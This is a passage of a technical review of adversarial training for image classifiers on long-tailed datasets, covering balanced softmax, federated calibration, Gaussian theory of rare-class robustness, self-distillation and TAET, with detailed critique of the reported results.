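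They also varied τ_b from 0 to 20. At 0, AT-BSL is plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-10-LT, robustness was sensitive to τ_b and peaked at 1, the value that Bayes' rule gives for a balanced test set. Raising τ_b to 2 would double the offset between trucks and aeroplanes from 3.9 to 7.8, as if there were 2,500 times as many aeroplanes as trucks. On CIFAR-100-LT, τ_b mattered less. Augmentation improved robustness on both datasets at every value they tested.

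Augmentation helped almost every class in CIFAR-10-LT, most clearly the five rarest (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). Cats remained the least robust class, even though six classes had fewer training images.

Balanced softmax has a less certain advantage with 100 classes. On CIFAR-100-LT with ResNet-18, AT-BSL reached 15.97% accuracy under AutoAttack without augmentation. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a method for balanced data that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training, reached 18.61%. With AutoAugment, AWP reached 19.37% and AT-BSL 18.90%. AT-BSL had much higher clean accuracy (48.39% compared with 41.07%), so it still offers a good trade-off, but correcting for class size was not the most effective way to improve robustness on this dataset. On a long-tailed version of Tiny-ImageNet, balanced softmax raised robust accuracy only from 11.37% to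 11.83%, and RandAugment raised it to 12.73%.

### The same correction across many devices

In federated learning, several devices or institutions, called clients, train a shared network without exchanging their data. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends the new weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result for the next round. In federated adversarial training, each client trains on attacked versions of its own images. Clients often have different class mixes, so a class can be rare for one client and common for another even if the pooled data are balanced.

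Suppose one client has 900 images of aeroplanes and 100 of trucks, and another has the reverse. For an image equally typical of both classes, ordinary training teaches the first client's network to give "aeroplane" a probability of 90% and the second's to give it 10%. The server then averages two networks that have learned conflicting answers.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, addressed the conflict with the balanced softmax formula, but they calculated the offsets separately for each client:

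L = −log( π_y e^(z_y) / Σ_j π_j e^(z_j) ), with π_y = n_y/n + δ

Here n_y is the client's number of images of class y, n is its total number of images, and δ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite when the client has no images of a class. In the example, the offsets account for the 90% and the 10%, and both networks can learn equal logits for the ambiguous image. The formula also helps when a class is missing. Under ordinary cross-entropy, a client with no trucks can reduce its loss by lowering the truck logit on every image. With calibration, the truck term in the denominator is only δ·e^(z_truck), so lowering the logit barely reduces the loss.

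Chen and colleagues supported this with a proof that, as the amount of data grows, the variance between the clients' weights goes to zero with calibration but settles at a positive value without it. The proof makes two strong assumptions, that images of a given class have the same distribution on every client and that one true set of weights describes them. Each client attacks its own current network, so the perturbed images of a class can be distributed differently across clients even if the clean images are not. Deep networks can also represent the same function with many different sets of weights. The proof has little bearing on a client with only a handful of images in some class.

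CalFAT also uses the offsets in the attack, which searches for the perturbation that moves the calibrated probabilities furthest from those on the clean image. Unlike REAT's class weights, these offsets can change the direction of a PGD attack. In Chen and colleagues' ablation, removing the offsets from the weight update did much more harm than removing them from the attack.

They tested CalFAT on four image datasets with a strongly skewed division of each class among the clients, and averaged five runs. The table compares it with the best result that any of six other federated methods achieved on each measure:

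| Dataset | Clean, best other | Clean, CalFAT | AutoAttack, best other | AutoAttack, CalFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.35 | 64.69 | 22.47 | 22.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.92 | 44.57 | 10.87 | 11.49 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 58.41 | 84.15 | 31.63 | 32.57 |
| ImageNet subset | 34.25 | 49.89 | 11.98 | 12.30 |

CalFAT raised clean accuracy by 10 to 26 points but accuracy under AutoAttack by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, its advantage under PGD was 3.9 points, so testing with PGD alone would make the method look much more robust than it is. Wu and colleagues had seen a similar gap between clean and robust gains with most of the standard remedies.

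Most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 came from the offset in the weight update. Adding the calibrated loss to plain federated adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 46.96% to 63.91% and PGD accuracy from 26.74% to 30.72%, close to CalFAT's 64.69% and 31.12%. Chen and colleagues also reported that their loss outperformed standard logit adjustment, which gave 59.79% and 28.84%. The two formulas are almost identical if both use a client's own class sizes, so it is unclear what would cause the four-point difference in clean accuracy.

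*Logit Calibration and Feature Contrast for Robust Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2024) keeps the correction by calibrating logits in each client's training, and adds a term that contrasts features across the whole system.

### When the pooled data are long-tailed too

CalFAT's CIFAR experiments divided balanced datasets among the clients, so a class that was rare for one client was common for another. *FedCART* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the harder case in which some classes are also rare in the pooled data. CalFAT's offsets should still remove the bias towards common classes, because each client corrects for its own class mix. But the offsets cannot change how few examples of a rare class, such as trucks, each client has to learn from.

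FedCART splits the network into a shared feature extractor and two classifiers. The clients train the features with a loss that aligns clean and attacked images, then send the server their weights and a summary of each class. The server uses these summaries to create the same number of artificial feature vectors for every class, and retrains the second classifier on them. This is a federated version of retraining the last layer on balanced data. *FedLTLib* (2026), a benchmark of federated methods for long-tailed data, describes a similar approach called CReFF, in which the server retrains the classifier on artificial features whose gradients approximate those of real data.

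According to a third-party write-up of *FedCART* on the website Paper Notes, each class summary is the average gradient that the class's images produce in the second classifier, and the server adjusts its artificial features until they produce matching gradients. The write-up also says that predictions use only the second classifier.

According to the same summary, FedCART reached 66.12% clean accuracy and 32.47% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 50, compared with 61.25% and 30.04% for CalFAT. In an ablation, removing the server's retraining step lowered clean accuracy from 67.24% to 40.95% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.90% to 23.48%. These figures need some caution because the summary also reports only 35.99% clean accuracy for CalFAT in a separate test on long-tailed data, presumably with different settings.

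FedCART's advantage over CalFAT was smallest on the classes with the fewest images. On CIFAR-100-LT, FedCART's accuracy under PGD was 15.34% on the middle classes, compared with 13.61% for CalFAT. On classes with fewer than 45 images, FedCART scored 9.09% and CalFAT scored 8.99%.

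## Why adversarial training can leave rare classes less robust than ordinary training (2025)

Most methods so far add remedies for ordinary long-tailed training to adversarial training. In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, Seungju Cho, Hongsin Lee and Changick Kim used a simple model with one common and one rare class to prove that adversarial training itself can reduce robustness on the rare class. In this model, the best adversarially trained classifier is less robust on that class than the best ordinary classifier, even against the attack used in training.

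The proof compares classifiers that exactly minimise their error over the true data distribution, so the result does not depend on a shortage of examples from rare classes.

### The best ordinary and robust classifiers

The common class has label +1 and the rare class has label −1, and common examples are r times as frequent. Each example has n inputs. Every input follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its centre is +η for the common class and −η for the rare class. The classifier answers "common" if

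(x_1 + … + x_n)/√n + b > 0

With b = 0, the boundary lies midway between the classes. A positive b moves it towards the rare class, so the classifier assigns more examples to the common class.

The inputs have equal weights because they are equally informative. Cho and colleagues argue for this by replacing a smaller weight with a larger one, but they overlook the noise this adds. Their conclusion is still correct, because Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, had derived the best robust classifier for a more general version of the model, and that classifier weights the inputs equally here. It is also linear, so a nonlinear classifier could not do better on these data.

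Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve below z. The clean error is Φ(−√n·η + b) on the rare class and Φ(−√n·η − b) on the common class. As in the one-dimensional SRAT example, an attack of size ε has the same effect as moving the centres closer together, to ±(η − ε), so replacing η with η − ε gives the robust errors.

Ordinary training minimises the clean error averaged over the imbalanced data:

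[ r·Φ(−m − b) + Φ(−m + b) ] / (r + 1), with m = √n·η

At the minimum, a small change in b must add as many errors in one class as it removes in the other. This requires r·e^(−(m+b)²/2) = e^(−(m−b)²/2), and taking logarithms gives log r = 2mb. Adversarial training minimises the same expression with m = √n·(η − ε). The two solutions are

b_ordinary = log r / (2√n·η)

b_robust = log r / (2√n·(η − ε))

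and the robust errors on the rare class are

ordinary training: Φ( −√n·(η − ε) + log r / (2√n·η) )

adversarial training: Φ( −√n·(η − ε) + log r / (2√n·(η − ε)) )

The two errors differ only in the denominator of the class-size term. Since η − ε is smaller than η, adversarial training has the higher error whenever r is above 1. When the classes are the same size, log r is zero and the two classifiers are identical.

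Bayes' rule helps explain the difference. On clean data, the log-odds that an example is common are 2η(x_1 + … + x_n) + log r. On attacked data, they are 2(η − ε)(x_1 + … + x_n) + log r. The inputs are weaker evidence after an attack, so class size has more influence on the prediction. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) had already described this effect as an amplified class imbalance. If ε is half of η, the best robust classifier puts its boundary where an ordinary one would if the imbalance ratio were r², so a ratio of 50 has the effect of a ratio of 2,500.

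### How much robustness the rare class loses

With n = 2, η = 1 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give these robust accuracies:

| Imbalance ratio | Rare class, ordinary | Rare class, adversarial | Common class, ordinary | Common class, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 5 | 55% | 33% | 90% | 97% |
| 50 | 25% | 2% | 98% | 99.97% |

Cho and colleagues trained logistic regressions on data from this model at ratios of 1, 2 and 5. Accuracy on the rare class fell as the ratio rose, and adversarial training lowered its robust accuracy further.

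Adversarial training still achieves its objective of lowering the average robust error over the imbalanced data. That error is 13.8% at a ratio of 5, compared with 15.8% for ordinary training, and 1.95% at a ratio of 50, compared with 3.27%. At a ratio of 50, a classifier that always predicted the common class would have an error of 1.96%, so the best robust classifier almost ignores the rare class. Mądry's small network had behaved similarly with equal classes, predicting one class for every image.

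The rare class's clean accuracy also falls, from 80% with the ordinary classifier to 61% with the robust one at a ratio of 5, and from 51% to 9% at a ratio of 50. In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) proved that adversarial robustness widens the gap in clean accuracy between a common and a rare Gaussian class, and their formula contains the same log r / (η − ε) term. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT fell more steeply from common to rare classes with adversarial training.

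Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues also found that the best robust classifier's average clean error can rise at first as the classes become more unequal. When all inputs are equally informative, this happens if ε is more than half of η. An ordinary classifier's average clean error falls instead, because guessing the common class is right more often.

### Removing the class-size term

If log r is removed from both formulas, b is zero in both and the two classifiers become identical. Each class then has 76% robust accuracy at every imbalance ratio. In this model, balanced softmax removes log r exactly, as does subtracting it from the log-odds after training or giving each rare example r times the weight.

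At a ratio of 5, the correction raises robust accuracy on the rare class from 33% to 76% but lowers it on the common class from 97% to 76%. The average over the two classes improves, so the correction helps if the test set is balanced. If the test data are as imbalanced as the training data, it raises robust error from 13.8% to 24%.

In this model, the disadvantage of adversarial training comes entirely from the position of the boundary. If a rare class in a real dataset remains weak after a full correction for class size, something else must be causing the weakness.

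### Inputs that an attack can reverse

The model leaves out the main benefit of adversarial training, because both classifiers weigh the inputs in the same way and adversarial training changes only b. At a ratio of 5, the ordinary classifier in the model has 73% robust accuracy on a balanced test set and the adversarially trained one has 65%. In real networks, adversarial training gives the higher robust accuracy. At the usual perturbation budget, ordinary networks have almost none, whereas plain adversarial training reached 29.30% under PGD in Cho and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10-LT.

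Hu and colleagues discuss an example with four strong inputs, centred at ±1, and 48 weak ones, centred at ±0.5. An attack of size 0.75 can reverse a typical weak input but not a typical strong one. The ordinary classifier uses all 52 inputs, while the best robust classifier uses only the four strong ones. On clean data, at an imbalance ratio of about 7.4, the ordinary classifier has an error below 0.1% on both classes, but the robust one misclassifies half of the rare class.

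They calculated only clean errors. Under the attack, the same example gives these accuracies on the rare class:

| Imbalance ratio | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 69% |
| 5 | 7% | 13% |
| 50 | 4% | 0.03% |

The two classifiers do equally well on the rare class at a ratio of 7.4. At lower ratios, ignoring the weak inputs helps the rare class more than the shifted boundary hurts it, and at higher ratios it helps less. The corollary of Cho and colleagues therefore does not hold in general, even for linear classifiers. Removing the class-size term would give the rare class 69% accuracy at any ratio, so the correction helps even more here than in the simpler model. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) uses a similar mixture of robust and non-robust inputs to study training perturbations of different sizes for different classes.

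The effect also depends on the shape of the distribution. With Gaussian data, an input far from the centre is very strong evidence for one class, so a classifier can still recognise some rare-class examples however large the imbalance. Hu and colleagues also studied the Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are much more likely and therefore weaker evidence. If the class centres are at ±1 and the imbalance ratio is at least 18, the best ordinary and robust classifiers both assign every input to the common class, so adversarial training makes no difference. If the centres are far enough apart for the given imbalance, adversarial training reduces the clean error on the rare class.

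Experiments by Hu and colleagues gave mixed support to the Gaussian theory. On MNIST, with a linear classifier, adversarial training widened the gap in clean accuracy between the two classes, and more so at higher imbalance ratios, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, the extra gap almost disappeared at ratios of 5 and 10, because the ordinarily trained network already had close to 0% accuracy on the rare class. Hu and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 images are more scattered than a Gaussian model allows. But the CIFAR-10 network had only two layers, so this result is weak evidence about the deeper networks used in most studies.

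### The test on CIFAR-10-LT

Cho and colleagues checked their corollary by training networks on CIFAR-10-LT at several imbalance ratios, with and without adversarial training. They tested the networks against PGD attacks with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The adversarially trained networks were much more robust on average over all classes, but the ordinary networks were more robust on the tail classes, as the corollary predicts. The paper shows these results only as a plot.

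The perturbation budget is 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, which limits the claim a good deal. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary networks trained on full CIFAR-10 had 100% robust error in every class at 8/255. An ordinary network could hardly do better on a long-tailed version. Plain adversarial training reached only 1.0% robust accuracy on trucks, the rarest class, under PGD at 8/255 and an imbalance ratio of 50. So at the standard budget, adversarial training cannot leave the rarest class meaningfully less robust than ordinary training does, even though it gives that class almost no robustness.

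A small perturbation budget also makes the test partly a comparison of clean accuracy. Boundary error shrinks with the budget, so a network with ordinary training that classifies many more clean trucks correctly can still score higher than an adversarially trained one under a weak attack, even if its correct predictions are easier to change.

The result also depends on the size of the training perturbations, but Cho and colleagues specify the perturbation budget for this comparison only for the test. In their Gaussian example, suppose the imbalance ratio is 5 and the test attack is a quarter of its original size. Ordinary training then gives 75% robust accuracy on the rare class. Adversarial training gives 72% if it uses the smaller attack, but 54% if it uses the original one. Similarly, in a test at 2/255, adversarial training could appear to have a much larger disadvantage if it used 8/255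 than if it used 2/255.

PGD may also overstate the robustness of the ordinary networks if their predictions are very confident, so AutoAttack would be a safer test. Applying balanced softmax to both networks would test the theory more directly. If the class-size term causes the ordinary network's advantage on tail classes, most of that advantage should disappear.

### Why rare classes stay weak after the correction

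Results at the standard budget suggest that the class-size term matters a lot but is not the only cause. In Cho and colleagues' experiments at a ratio of 50, balanced softmax raised accuracy on trucks under PGD from 1.0% to 22.0%. This was still well below the 35.9% average over all classes, although trucks are relatively easy to recognise. Xu and colleagues measured 65.7% on cars and 59.2% on ships after adversarial training on full CIFAR-10 with a similar network.

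A class can be weak because it is difficult, even when the data are balanced. Xu and colleagues studied two Gaussian classes of equal size, one more spread out than the other. The more spread-out class already has the higher error under ordinary training, and adversarial training moves the boundary further towards it. Balanced softmax doesn't change this, because log r is zero when the classes are equal in size. On full CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised clean error from 11.3% to 34.8% on cats, but only from 1.8% to 6.1% on cars. It reduced robust error from 100% to 82.7% on cats and from 100% to 34.3% on cars. Difficulty probably explains why cats remain weak in CIFAR-10-LT despite being the fourth-largest class, but it is unlikely to explain why trucks are weak.

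Scarce data is more plausible for trucks. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved that adversarial training can increase robust error when there are few examples, even with balanced classes. In their model, one input determines the class and many others contain only noise. With fewer examples than inputs, a linear classifier can fit the training data partly by using the noise. Its weight on the informative input, relative to the rest, is

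(s − 2ε) / (2γ)

where s is the distance between the classes along the informative input and γ is the margin that the noise alone provides. A larger training perturbation makes the informative input less useful for separating the training examples, so the classifier relies more on noise that will be different at test time.

The result applies only to attacks aimed at the informative part of an input, and the experiments used visible changes, such as a black square two pixels wide on CIFAR-10 images. Clarysse and colleagues did not show the same reversal for small changes to every pixel, which most work on long-tailed data uses.

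Moving the boundary cannot always make up for scarce data. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) analyses ordinary training on two Gaussian classes with very many input features. When the difference between the classes is moderately strong, a wider margin for the rare class brings the error rates of both classes close to zero, while a classifier with equal margins misclassifies almost every rare example. When the difference is too weak, the average of the two error rates is about 50% or higher whatever the margins.

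In Cho and colleagues' experiments with balanced softmax, PGD accuracy on trucks fell from 22.0% at the best epoch to 8.7% at the last, while the average over all classes fell from 35.9% to 29.4%. The class sizes and offsets stayed the same throughout, so the class-size term alone cannot explain the drop. Gradual memorisation of the 100 truck images would produce this pattern and would also weaken the offset's effect on the loss.

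## Balanced teachers and two-stage training (2025)

Two methods from 2025 aim to improve on balanced softmax for the rarest classes. In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, Cho and colleagues followed their Gaussian theorem with a method that trains a second network on rebalanced data and uses its predictions to guide the main one. TAET (Two-Stage Adversarial Equalization Training) replaces balanced softmax with a loss that depends on how badly the model performs on each class. Both methods also reduce robust overfitting, so it is hard to tell how much of either method's improvement comes from addressing class rarity.

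### A balanced teacher for a long-tailed student

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation the two have the same architecture.

Cho and colleagues first build a balanced training set for the teacher. Every class gets γ·n_1 images, where n_1 is the number of images in the rarest class and γ is half the imbalance ratio. For CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 50, that makes 2,500 images per class. They drop half of the aeroplanes and about a quarter of the cars, and repeat images from the other eight classes until each has 2,500. Each image of a truck, the rarest class, appears 25 times. The balanced set has 25,000 images, compared with 14,000 in the original, although the paper calls it a sub-dataset.

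The teacher goes through plain adversarial training on this set for 30 epochs. The student then trains for 100 epochs on the original long-tailed data, with the loss

L = L_BSL( f(x + δ), y ) + α · L_KD( f(x + δ), f_B(x) )

L_BSL is the balanced softmax loss on the attacked image. L_KD is the distillation loss, weighted by α. It measures how far the student's output on the attacked image differs from the output of the teacher f_B on the clean image. L_KD resembles the consistency term in TRADES, except that the target comes from a fixed network. The two terms are compatible because balanced softmax fits the student's raw logits to equal class proportions, and the teacher learned from data with equal proportions.

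Training on the teacher's probabilities may help by penalising extreme confidence, an effect unrelated to class size. An ordinary label gives "truck" a probability of 1, so the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident about its 100 training trucks, even when it is only memorising them. A teacher might give one of those pictures 50% for truck and 20% for car. The distillation term is smallest when the student matches those figures, so it rises if the student becomes more confident than the teacher.

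Wu and colleagues had found that resampling throughout training lowered robust accuracy. Here the resampling affects only the teacher, and the student still learns its features from the original data.

### Near-zero accuracy on trucks

On CIFAR-10-LT, Cho and colleagues report the rarest class, trucks, separately. These are their results with ResNet-18 at an imbalance ratio of 50. MART is a defence for balanced data that gives more weight to images the network is unsure of. All but the last column come from each method's best epoch:

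| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Trucks, clean | Trucks, PGD | Trucks, PGD, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.71 | 27.57 | 12.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| TRADES | 45.79 | 27.01 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| MART | 44.03 | 27.59 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| AWP | 51.69 | 30.35 | 5.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| AT-BSL | 68.43 | 32.27 | 63.2 | 22.0 | 8.7 |
| REAT | 68.34 | 32.45 | 69.5 | 29.1 | 11.6 |
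| RoBal | 70.54 | 28.83 | 70.4 | 33.1 | 15.9 |
| Self-distillation | 70.81 | 34.32 | 73.8 | 36.9 | 36.2 |

The four methods designed for balanced data recognised at most 10 of the 1,000 test trucks under attack. This failure is barely visible in the overall averages. RoBal classified 33 times as many trucks correctly as plain adversarial training under PGD, but its overall robustness under AutoAttack was only 1.3 points higher.

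AWP's figure of 0.2% is doubtful. The paper's tables list identical values for all five of its best-epoch results, including overall PGD accuracy, on ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10, so one set is probably a copying error. The other three methods scored between 0.5% and 1.0%, so the general finding doesn't depend on AWP.

Most failures on trucks under standard methods occur even without an attack, since plain adversarial training recognised only 12.7% of clean trucks. Balanced softmax raised that to 63.2%, but only 35% of those correct predictions stayed correct under PGD. With self-distillation from the balanced teacher, 50% did, close to the 55% for all classes. Balanced softmax had already fixed most of the clean errors on trucks, and the balanced teacher mainly made correct predictions harder for an attack to change.

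### The advertised gain

The paper's abstract gives an improvement of 20.3 points in PGD accuracy on the tail of CIFAR-10-LT. That is the difference between 36.2% and RoBal's 15.9% at the last epoch. At each method's best epoch, the difference is 3.8 points. The advertised gains on the other two datasets also come from the last epoch:

| Dataset | Gain over the best rival, last epoch | Gain over the best rival, best epoch |
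|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 20.3 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet-LT | 3.8 | 3.0 |

(The tail is one class on CIFAR-10-LT, the last 10 classes on CIFAR-100-LT and the last 20 on Tiny-ImageNet-LT.)

So most of the 20.3-point gain comes from resisting overfitting. RoBal lost 17.2 points on trucks between its best and last epochs, while self-distillation lost 0.7. This resistance is still useful because early stopping requires held-out images to find when robustness peaks, and anyone with only 100 truck images will be reluctant to set some aside. But a user who does stop early gets a much smaller benefit than the abstract suggests.

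The 3.8-point gain on trucks is uncertain because the paper gives tail accuracy only under PGD. RoBal's overall accuracy was 6.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with drops of 4.5 points for self-distillation and 3.6 for AT-BSL. PGD probably overstates the robustness of both RoBal and self-distillation on trucks, and does so more for RoBal.

Self-distillation protected much less against overfitting on a larger network. With WideResNet-34-10, it reached 35.97% under AutoAttack at its best epoch, 3.7 points more than AT-BSL, and 33.7% on trucks under PGD. By the last epoch, accuracy on trucks had dropped to 12.7%, which was still the best of the methods tested. A network with more capacity evidently overfits even with soft targets from a teacher.

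### What the teacher contributes

The teacher was a poor classifier, with 35.71% clean accuracy and 14.94% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 10, compared with 45.38% and 18.04% for AT-BSL. Its only advantage was that its accuracy was more even across classes, with 14.1% on tail classes under PGD compared with 12.4% for AT-BSL. The student exceeded the teacher on every measure, with 46.13% clean accuracy, 22.42% under PGD and 17.9% on tail classes under PGD.

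Cho and colleagues also tried teachers trained with RoBal, REAT and balanced softmax, and the balanced teacher produced the best students. They take this as evidence that balance is what matters in a teacher.

Their test of the resampling rate complicates that reading. With γ = 1, no image is repeated, and the teacher trains on only 50 images per class, 5,000 in all. At the highest distillation weight they tried, a student with this teacher reached 20.41% under PGD and 14.9% on the tail, compared with 21.76% and 18.0% for a student with the standard teacher. AT-BSL scored 15.36% and 9.1% at its last epoch, which is probably the right comparison because the standard-teacher figures nearly match the method's last-epoch results. A teacher trained on a quarter of the data thus produced about four-fifths of the overall gain and two-thirds of the gain on the tail. The distillation weight had a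 larger effect. With the standard teacher, raising it from the lowest value to the highest increased PGD accuracy from 16.38% to 21.76%, so much of the benefit may come simply from learning from soft targets.

Copying rare images cannot replace missing ones, and the results at different imbalance ratios are consistent with this. On the tail classes of CIFAR-100-LT under PGD, self-distillation beat the best of RoBal, REAT and AT-BSL by 5.2 points at a ratio of 10, 2.9 at 20 and only 1.0 at 50, where the rarest class has ten training images and self-distillation scored 5.2%. The gain was also smaller at a ratio of 5 (2.6 points), where imbalance had hurt the other methods less.

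Data augmentation provides some of the same benefit as self-distillation. On CIFAR-100-LT, adding AutoAugment raised AT-BSL's accuracy from 15.73% to 18.66% under AutoAttack, and its tail accuracy from 12.4% to 16.4% under PGD. Self-distillation gained less, rising from 18.73% to 20.08% under AutoAttack and from 17.9% to 18.0% on the tail under PGD. Its lead over AT-BSL on the tail therefore shrank from 5.5 points to 1.6.

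Self-distillation improves robustness less on average across all classes than on the tail. On CIFAR-100-LT without augmentation, it was only 0.15 points more robust than AWP under AutoAttack, although its PGD accuracy on the tail was twice as high. On Tiny-ImageNet-LT, it reached 12.57% under AutoAttack, compared with 11.99% for REAT. The CIFAR-100-LT results varied little across five runs, with standard deviations of 0.15 points for PGD accuracy and 0.11 for the tail.

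### What the second network costs

Cho and colleagues give no training times, but their settings allow an estimate of the computation. At an imbalance ratio of 50 on CIFAR-10-LT, the student processes 14,000 images in each of 100 epochs and the teacher 25,000 in each of 30. Both use a ten-step attack, so training the teacher takes a little over half as much computation as training the student. The teacher uses batches of 32 images and the student batches of 128, so the teacher makes about 23,000 weight updates, twice as many as the student.

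To check that the gain didn't come from extra computation, they trained the competing methods for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100-LT. AT-BSL's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 15.73% to 14.56%, and REAT's fell by a similar amount. This rules out longer training as an explanation, but the test is weak because both methods were already overfitting at 100 epochs.

### Why TAET starts without an attack

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) begin *TAET* with two criticisms of AT-BSL. In their runs, its robustness peaked around epoch 25 of 100 and then declined. Its offsets also depend only on class size, so it does not help classes, such as cats, that are weak for other reasons.

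For the first 40 of 100 epochs, TAET trains on clean images with ordinary cross-entropy, and robustness stays near zero. At epoch 41 it switches to adversarial training with a new loss, and robustness then rises quickly. Wang and colleagues suspected that low clean accuracy was limiting robustness, and cross-entropy raises clean accuracy fast. Their suspicion is true at least in the sense that a network that misclassifies a clean image will usually misclassify the attacked version too. The second-stage loss also contains squared terms, which can be unstable early in training, when the losses are large and changing quickly. An epoch without attacks also takes much less computation.

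### The second-stage loss

During the second stage, a ten-step PGD attack maximises plain cross-entropy. The weight update then minimises

L = α·L_BCL + β·L_HDL + γ·L_RCEL

with all three weights equal to 0.1. (These symbols have nothing to do with the α and γ of self-distillation.) If L_c is the average loss on attacked images of class c, L̄ is the mean of these averages and C is the number of classes, the terms are

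L_BCL = (1/C) Σ_c L_c

L_HDL = (1/C) Σ_c (L_c − L̄)²

L_RCEL = Σ_c ( L_c / Σ_j L_j )²

The balanced cross-class loss, L_BCL, gives every class the same total weight, so it amounts to reweighting by 1/n_c. The hierarchical deviation loss, L_HDL, is the variance of the class losses and penalises unevenness. Wang and colleagues describe L_RCEL, the rare class emphasis loss, as giving more weight to rare classes, but class size appears nowhere in it. Expanding the square gives

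L_RCEL = (1/C) · (1 + L_HDL / L̄²)

so it is the same variance measured relative to the mean. It emphasises classes with a high loss, whether they are rare or not.

The variance penalty has an awkward side effect. Differentiating the first two terms shows that an increase in L_c changes the total loss at a rate proportional to

α + 2β (L_c − L̄)

Suppose the mean loss is 1.5, the truck loss is 2.5 and the aeroplane loss is 0.8. With α = β, trucks get three times the weight of an average class, as intended. Aeroplanes get −0.4 times the weight of an average class, so the update makes the network worse at recognising them. With ten classes, the third term barely changes these weights. In general, the weight becomes negative for any class whose loss is more than α/(2β) below the mean.

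The paper's test of eight combinations of the three weights, each set to 0.1 or 0.05, is consistent with negative weights being harmful. The lowest PGD results, 31.24% and 33.14%, came from the two combinations in which β was twice α, the setting most likely to produce negative weights. The others ranged from 33.56% to 35.15%.

The size of the loss weights may also be a confound. With their optimiser, multiplying a loss by 0.1 has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by ten and multiplying weight decay by ten, and stronger weight decay can reduce overfitting. Halving all three weights hardly changed the result (35.04% compared with 35.15%), but the tested combinations do not show what happens near 1, the usual weight of a loss.

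### Balanced robustness

Wang and colleagues argue that work on long-tailed robustness should report balanced robustness, the mean of the robust accuracies of the individual classes:

balanced robustness = (1/C) Σ_c R_c

where R_c is the share of class c's test images that the network classifies correctly under attack. Ordinary robust accuracy weights each R_c by the class's share of the test set. If every class has the same number of test images, the two are identical, so papers that used the standard balanced test set of CIFAR-10 had been reporting balanced robustness all along.

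The distinction matters in the TAET experiments because their test set was long-tailed too. AT-BSL's clean accuracy of 58.63% on dogs, for instance, corresponds to 163 of 278 images, and 278 is what the usual formula gives for dogs when the largest class has 1,000 images and the ratio is 10. The paper reports both measures under AutoAttack:

| Imbalance ratio | AT-BSL, ordinary | AT-BSL, balanced | TAET, ordinary | TAET, balanced |
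|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.99 | 25.26 | 37.10 | 30.57 |
| 20 | 36.40 | 21.46 | 39.90 | 27.84 |
| 50 | 44.19 | 19.79 | 44.62 | 25.30 |
| 100 | 45.78 | 18.29 | 47.78 | 22.98 |

Both methods seem to become more robust under the ordinary measure as the data become more imbalanced, but less robust under the balanced measure. This is a strong argument for using the balanced measure on datasets whose test images are also long-tailed, as is often the case with medical datasets.

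Balanced robustness has two weaknesses. It is noisy when a rare class has few test images. At an imbalance ratio of 100, a test set built this way contains ten trucks, and each one changes balanced robustness by a full point. The metric is also an average, so it does not replace a separate figure for the tail. A model trained on CIFAR-10-LT with plain adversarial training can have a balanced robustness above 29% under PGD but recognise only 1% of attacked trucks.

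### TAET's results and cost

At an imbalance ratio of 10, TAET's balanced robustness under AutoAttack was 5.3 points higher than AT-BSL's and 4.5 points higher than that of MART, the next best method. Its balanced clean accuracy was 74.67%, about the same as REAT's 74.56%. Under PGD, TAET recognised 27% of trucks and 36% of ships, compared with 19% and 22% for AT-BSL. The two were nearly equal on dogs. The paper's Carlini–Wagner results, which show TAET leading AT-BSL by more than 40 points, are best set aside. AT-BSL's accuracy under that attack is ten points below its accuracy under AutoAttack, which would be very strange if both attacks had the same perturbation budget, and the supplement describes a version of Carlini–Wagner that limits the overall length of the perturbation.

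All these results come from the last epoch. Wang and colleagues themselves observed that AT-BSL peaks around epoch 25, so it was scored after about 75 epochs of overfitting. Cho and colleagues measured 32.27% under AutoAttack for AT-BSL at its best epoch, with the same network and a harder imbalance ratio of 50. TAET's 30.57% at a ratio of 10 is lower, which is a reason to treat its 5.3-point gain as specific to late training.

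The cross-entropy stage accounts for little of the gain in robustness. Starting with cross-entropy instead of the new loss raised clean accuracy by 7.2 points and balanced robustness under AutoAttack by 1.0. Reducing the training attack from ten steps to five lowered robustness from 31.17% to 19.77%, probably because five steps could not reach the full perturbation budget of 8/255. Each step appears to have been 1/255, and the attack starts almost exactly at the clean image, so five steps can go no further than about 5/255.

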